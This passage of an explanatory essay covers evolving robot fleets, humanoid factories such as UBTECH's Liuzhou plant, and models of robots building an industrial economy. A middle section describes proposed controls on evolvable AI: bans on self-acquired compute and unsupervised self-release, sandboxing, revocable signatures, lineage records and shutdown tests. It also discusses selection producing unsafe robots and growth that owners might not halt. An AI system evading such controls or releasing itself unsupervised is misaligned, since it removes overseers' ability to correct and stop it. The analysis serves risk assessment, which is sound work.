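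Pilgrim and colleagues chose two traits they expected to be linked, so the experiment does not show how often such side effects occur. But the mechanism would work in robots. Even an owner who set the selection criterion and controlled all the copying might breed a dangerous fleet without intending to. For example, keeping the controllers that use the least battery power might produce robots that no longer look behind them before reversing.

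### Thresholds for a robot fleet

Regulators need more than the labels "breeding programme" and "open population" if the first can go wrong and the second can still be harmless. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose checking whether an AI system and the software around it together have everything the system needs to evolve. They list five properties to assess, and count robots as one way a system can act on its surroundings.

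| Property | Eight light-seeking robots | Centrally updated fleet | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes new copies by itself | Yes, by wireless exchange | No, the owner releases them | Only inside the experiment |
| Passes on lasting changes | Controller genotype | Controller weights | Agent's code |
| Produces variation | Mutation | Retraining | Rewriting by a language model |
| Undergoes selection | By performance and by meeting other robots | By the owner's tests, if versions compete | By programming tests |
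| Can act on its surroundings | In a test arena | Wherever the robots work | Through software tools |

The table shows why counting these properties is not enough to judge how dangerous a system is. The eight robots have all five properties but threaten nobody, because their bodies and task are so limited. The fleet lacks independent copying but could do far more damage. Rana and Singh do not say how to weigh the properties, and none of their six proposed thresholds is a number. Two would prohibit an AI system from acquiring cloud computing for itself or releasing itself without supervision. The other four would require safeguards, such as running the system in a sealed-off environment.

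Rana and Singh also want developers to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, model changes and settings. If a dangerous fault appeared in one robot, its owner could trace it to the ancestor where it began and withdraw all of that ancestor's descendants. Variants would carry a digital signature that the developer could revoke. In a robot fleet, this requirement would stop neighbouring robots from exchanging controllers that nobody had approved. Like the master-version check for self-copying machines, it works only while every robot checks signatures. They therefore add shutdown tests under unfamiliar conditions and independent logs of risky actions.

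The rule against unsupervised release would slow selection in a fleet the most, because a person would have to review each new version. At 140 seconds per generation, robots could complete about 600 generations in a day. If a reviewer took a day over each release, the working fleet would receive one new controller a day. The company could still run hundreds of generations on test robots between releases, so the reviewer would need the lineage records to find out what had changed.

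## Factories where robots help build robots

The number of robots limits how far a controller can spread, and some companies now use robots to build more robots. The Chinese robot maker UBTECH opened a plant for industrial humanoids in Liuzhou on 12 September 2026. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026) gives the plant's capacity as 10,000 robots a year, with one leaving the line every 10 minutes.

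At that pace, building 10,000 robots over a year takes about 1,670 hours, or 32 hours a week. The planned output therefore needs only one shift, with some time left for stoppages. A line that ran nonstop would make about 52,600 robots a year if suppliers could keep up.

The 10 minutes is the time between finished robots, and each robot takes far longer to make. Testing alone takes more than four hours, according to *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf* (曹, 2026), so at full pace at least 24 robots would be in testing at any moment.

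Actual output may be much lower than the stated capacity. *每10分钟下线1台 机器人造机器人！优必选超级智慧工厂年规划产能超万台* (张 and 刘, 2026) describes one robot every 10 minutes as the pace the line was designed for. UBTECH sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size*. It sold 921 in the first half of 2026, which the new plant could make in about a week if it ran day and night at its design pace. KrASIA's *UBTech to ramp up output* reported that the company had planned to raise annual output to 5,000 in 2026 and 10,000 in 2027.

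### Who does what in Liuzhou

The humanoids in the plant mostly move materials. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that UBTECH's Cruzr Y1 and Cruzr S2 unload and stack pallets, load parts and carry them around the plant alongside human staff. According to 张 and 刘, 3D vision lets the robots handle shifted boxes and varying stacks.

Final assembly uses robot arms designed to work beside people, power-assisted lifting gear, driverless carts and benches that rotate 360 degrees. The lifting gear is meant to spare workers heavy loads, which suggests people still do much of the assembly. Each robot has more than 2,000 screws of over 50 kinds, so at full pace the plant must drive more than three screws a second. A special tightening system supplies the screws, sets the force and records the result.

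UBTECH's humanoids are not yet as productive as people. The research institute MERICS reports that the company wants its Walker robots to reach 80 per cent of human productivity by 2027, and that it still has to improve their hands and motion control. At 80 per cent of human speed, a robot that swapped its own batteries and worked 22 hours a day would do about as much work as two people on eight-hour shifts.

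Like other humanoid makers, UBTECH depends on suppliers, and it credits China's supply chain with cutting its manufacturing costs by up to 30 per cent a year. A typical humanoid needs 20 to 40 precision reducers, gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb slowly. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, lists reducers, motors, sensors and screws among the parts that come from upstream suppliers. UBTECH's robots help with the last step of a long production chain, so the plant has very little closure.

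Similar plants exist, although UBTECH calls its own the first of its kind. Five months earlier, *China's new factory is producing one humanoid robot every 30 minutes* (Reid, 2026) described another Chinese plant with a capacity of 10,000 humanoids a year. At one robot every half hour, it would need 5,000 working hours to make them, three times as many as the Liuzhou plant. A smaller line in Shenzhen assembles a research robot in two hours and can make 500 to 1,000 a year, according to China Daily's *Shenzhen launches first humanoid robot production line* (2026). The engineering company ABB also uses robots to build robots at a $150 million factory in Shanghai.

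If the Liuzhou plant bred robots, it could build a generation of 100 in about 17 hours and finish testing them about four hours later. RoboFab would need ten weeks to build as many. The plant can already mix Walker and Cruzr models on one line, and its software links each robot's serial number to its parts, assembly settings and test data, so comparing variants would be easy. But building a robot every 10 minutes depends on a steady supply of standard parts. A longer leg or a stronger joint might need new moulds and new orders from suppliers before the first robot could be built. At full speed, selection could act only on combinations of existing parts, as it did with the cube robots.

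### How long a new body takes to reach the whole fleet

For a fleet of constant size,

replacement time = robots in service / robots built per year

At 10,000 robots a year, the plant would take ten years to replace a fleet of 100,000. If each robot lasts only five years, the plant can keep no more than 50,000 in service. Running it day and night at its design pace, or opening four more plants like it, would cut the replacement time to about two years.

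Parts set a limit for the industry as a whole. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months, though from a tiny base and mostly for research and marketing. They then divided the world's annual output of each component by the number that a humanoid needs:

| Component | World output per year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids per year |
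|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

The ceiling of 500,000 robots a year assumes that every reducer goes into a robot. At that rate, replacing a fleet of 10 million would take 20 years. But the ceiling can rise. Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged.

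Growth also shortens replacement time, an effect the formula leaves out. Suppose a fleet doubles every year and few robots wear out. If the industry switches to a new design today, half of all robots will have it after a year, three quarters after two years and 90 per cent after about three years and four months, even if no old robots are scrapped. Slow replacement therefore protects much less during runaway growth in numbers than when the industry is stable.

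### What faster design can speed up

AI systems may also shorten the time needed to develop each new robot. The projects described above built very few of their designs: one AI-generated gorilla, three robots with modular legs and five dexterous ones. A commercial factory robot would probably need more prototypes, because it has to work near people for years without hurting them, and that requires much more testing than walking a short distance across a laboratory.

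Suppose a company needs 180 days to develop a new robot, of which *D* = 150 days go to design and *B* = 30 to building and testing. If AI makes the design work *s* times as fast, the whole cycle becomes faster by a factor of

(*D* + *B*) / (*D*/*s* + *B*)

| Design work | Length of cycle | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 180 days | 1 |
| 10 times as fast | 45 days | 4 |
| 100 times as fast | 31.5 days | 5.7 |
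| Instant | 30 days | 6 |

Instant design would make the cycle only six times as fast, and making design ten times as fast would already make the cycle four times as fast. This limit holds only if the physical work stays the same. If the 30 days of physical work consist of three rounds of building and testing, and better predictions make two of them unnecessary, the cycle with instant design falls to 10 days and the speed-up rises to 18 times.

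Mass production adds a stage that faster design does little to shorten. Denain and Rivière report that converting an American car plant to a new product takes 6 to 10 months. If conversion takes 240 days, the original cycle takes 420 days and the cycle with instant design takes 270, so instant design makes the cycle only about 1.6 times faster. Simulation can also help with conversion. UBTECH and Siemens built a digital copy of the Liuzhou workshop to test the layout of workstations, shelves and vehicles, which reduced on-site debugging.

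Trammell and Korinek (2023) reach a similar conclusion about whole economies. In the models they review, automating production is enough to greatly raise the growth rate, because machines can then copy themselves. Automating research speeds up this change but may not cause it unless production is automated too.

### How fast a robot industry could double

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), written for the research group Forethought, examines what happens when robots build more robots and the factories to make them. Davidson and Hadshar expect this feedback loop to start later and run more slowly than the one in which AI systems improve AI. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. Davidson and Hadshar think robot technology takes one to four years to double in efficiency. Each round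 of the loop also takes longer because building a robot takes longer than changing software.

A simple formula gives a first estimate of the speed. If a robot and everything it works with cost *C* to build, and the owner reinvests a net output of *R* per year in more of the same, then

doubling time = ln 2 × *C* / *R*

where ln 2 is about 0.69. With a cost of $100,000 and a net output of $50,000 a year, the doubling time is about 1.4 years. If the owner reinvests only half the output, it is 2.8 years.

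Robots will probably become cheaper as production grows. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) puts the cost of a humanoid at about $100,000 and assumes that every doubling of production cuts that cost by 20 per cent, as happened with solar power. Ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the production, would bring the cost down to about $10,000. At that cost and with the same net output, the formula would give a doubling time of seven weeks.

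That answer would be far too short, because *C* must also cover the new machine tools, buildings, mines and power stations that new robots need to be of much use. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour. Yet in his model, a fully automated economy takes about a year to double. When that economy grows as fast as it can, making robots accounts for only 1.4 per cent of its output, compared with 19.5 per cent for construction and 17.1 per cent for machinery.

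### An economy that copies itself

Binder set out the model in a four-article series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). The model assumes that robots and AI systems can do all human work but that production methods otherwise stay as they were in the United States in 2017. Government tables for that year record what each of 398 industries bought from the others. Other data show how much equipment each industry had and how fast it wore out.

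In the simplest case, there is only one industry. Suppose each dollar of its annual output uses up 50 cents of materials and 10 cents of replacement equipment, leaving 40 cents to invest. If another dollar of annual output requires 80 cents of new equipment, the industry can grow by 0.40/0.80, or 50 per cent a year, and double in 1.4 years.

For many industries, Binder solves the same problem with a matrix equation:

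*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *x* is a list of every industry's output. *Ax* is what the industries use up, *Dx* replaces their worn-out equipment, and *gBx* is the new equipment they need to grow at the rate *g*. The solution gives the fastest growth rate that all the industries can sustain together, and the mix of industries that achieves it. Nothing goes to consumers at this stage.

Binder then adds costs and delays one at a time. His growth rates correspond to these doubling times:

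| What the model includes | Plants used as much as now | Plants staffed day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Plus construction delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Plus some output for consumers | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The price of robots has surprisingly little effect on the doubling time. If the robots and computing needed to replace human labour cost ten times as much, the doubling time with plants used as they are now rises from 1.2 to 2.1 years. Household consumption has a larger effect than anything else in the table, because an economy that sends a large share of its output to households has less left for building machines.

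These maximum rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Machinery makes up 1.1 per cent of current American output, about a sixteenth of the share that mix requires. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore calculates the fastest route from the present economy to the better mix without letting living standards fall. Binder measures progress by energy output because every industry needs energy and its supply is slow to expand. If half of all output is reinvested and construction delays average six months, energy output takes 4.3 years to double for the first time and another 2.3 years to double again.

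Binder's model forecasts tens of millions of robots within a few years. That roughly agrees with Denain and Rivière, who based their estimate on factories and parts and assumed that ordinary human workers would do the building. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Making 10 million a year would take a thousand plants with the capacity of the one in Liuzhou. The agreement gives some support to the early years of the forecast, but it can't confirm the later doublings, when robots would have to build nearly everything.

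### Mines, chips and power stations

Growth this fast would use up the best ore, so mines would need more equipment for each tonne of metal. Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines to need two to three times as much over the first several doublings. Even 20 times as much would lengthen the doubling time in his model by only about two weeks, because mining those metals is a tiny part of the economy.

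This reply is convincing for metals that industry can find in poorer ore or replace. Binder suggests replacing copper with aluminium in motors and transformers, for example. Gold and silver are a harder case. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* made a quick estimate that extracting today's supply of both from common rock would cost more than the entire economy. Manufacturers would use less as prices rose, but electronics depend on gold to some extent.

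Another reader raised the stronger objection that doubling the production of advanced chips might be the main obstacle to doubling everything else, because the chip industry is extremely complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so the economy could make up for long delays by investing in more capacity early. He also acknowledged that his tables might not show a chip shortage, because they count chips as part of a larger industry.

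But a part can hold up growth even if it makes up a small share of the total, as the supply of 100 chip sets a month did in the earlier example. Binder's tables also average over all of an industry's products, so a simple motor controller and an advanced AI processor count as much the same thing. His model shows that the economy could afford to expand chip production, but it doesn't show that spending money could expand it quickly enough. Robots could avoid some of the problem by using older chips, which are easier to make in quantity, and leaving the most demanding computing to data centres.

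Energy slows growth more than metals do. Binder estimates that building enough equipment for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the world's oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. With plants staffed day and night, and ignoring delays and consumption, the doubling time is 0.9 years with fossil fuels at present costs. It rises to about 1.4 years with nuclear power and 1.5 with solar power and four hours of battery storage, using prices expected for 2030. Binder agrees with a reader that four hours of storage would not be enough.

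The table of doubling times seems to understate this effect. Its allowance for costlier mining and energy, which is meant to cover the switch to renewable power, raises the doubling time only to 1.0 years. If solar power raises it to 1.5 years and the later steps lengthen it in the same proportions, the final doubling time is a little over three years instead of 2.2. That is still far faster than any large economy has grown.

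A new factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months to build and can take as little as 6 to 9, according to Denain and Rivière, while in most Western countries it takes two years or more. In Binder's model, a delay of two years for buildings and six months for equipment lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years. He expects robots working day and night to finish a factory in three to six months.

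Some tasks may also resist automation. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes that they could learn the remaining task. Most of them could not quickly learn to maintain the machines that print advanced chips, for example.

### When better methods make build time matter more

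Binder's estimate is conservative in one respect because it keeps the methods of 2017, which automated industry would have good reason to change. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* removes offices and other things that only human workers need, improves the management of average plants, and replaces some durable equipment with cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment if the economy doubles every year, since it will be a negligible part of the economy for nearly all its useful life. Binder also allows a return to older methods, such as those of 1947, that used more labour and less machinery. These changes bring his central estimate of the doubling time to four to eight months.

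At these speeds, delays in construction take up a larger share of each doubling. Suppose equipment would let an industry grow at a rate *a* if new capacity worked immediately, but each addition takes a time *L* to build. The actual growth rate *g* then satisfies

*g* = *a* × e^(−*gL*)

If *a* is 2 per year, the doubling time is 4.2 months without delays and 7.3 months with a six-month delay. Making the equipment twice as productive would halve the doubling time if there were no delay, but with the delay it only reduces it from 7.3 months to 4.9. Better technology therefore brings smaller and smaller gains unless it also shortens construction.

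Power supply also limits growth, because a new power station has to produce as much energy as it took to build before the system can expand on its own output. If this payback takes *P* years, the doubling time can't be shorter than ln 2 × *P*. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts *P* at about 1.6 years for today's solar power, which gives a minimum doubling time of 1.1 years.

Binder then used the AI model Claude Opus 4.7 to help design a solar power system that uses much less material. Its panels last one year instead of 25, because newer panels would soon outnumber them in a rapidly growing system. Including storage and 1,000-kilometre power lines, the system takes about ten days to generate the energy needed to build it. After allowing for supply delays and the factories that make the system, Binder calculates that it could double in 16 days.

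The design exists only as a calculation, without a physical prototype, and it depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. If the panels are too thin, hail could destroy them before they generate as much energy as it took to make them. Known reserves of caesium and iodine would run out after a few doublings of world power supply, although other designs might do without caesium and producers could extract iodine from seawater. Even so, present energy payback times are a poor guide to the shortest possible time, because manufacturers choose to build panels that last for decades.

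Expanding the power supply faster would not make everything else double in 16 days. In Binder's model, with the improved methods and fossil fuels, setting every industry's energy needs to zero cut the doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half. Machine tools and steel then limited growth. Binder also thinks vehicles, robots and chips could limit growth more than energy, because they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing.

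### Whether anyone could call a halt

A robot industry that doubles every year would speed up selection among robots, even if nobody intended it. It would build more variants, spread new designs through a younger fleet, and fund more production of the most successful designs. But the growth in Binder's model comes from investment, and this growth does not meet the definition of runaway selection as long as owners decide what to build and can stop building it.

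Binder doubts that robot factories would stop expanding. He argues that if one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to another, and that a country that gave up the robots would fall behind one that kept them. If two countries started equal and each could grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, one that did so would produce about twice as much after two years as one that reinvested half.

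This argument about incentives is less certain than the arithmetic. Factories are large, use a lot of power, and currently need reducers and chips from a limited number of suppliers, so governments that agreed on a limit could check it more easily than a ban on copying software. The dependence on suppliers would weaken as the industry learned to make more of its own parts.
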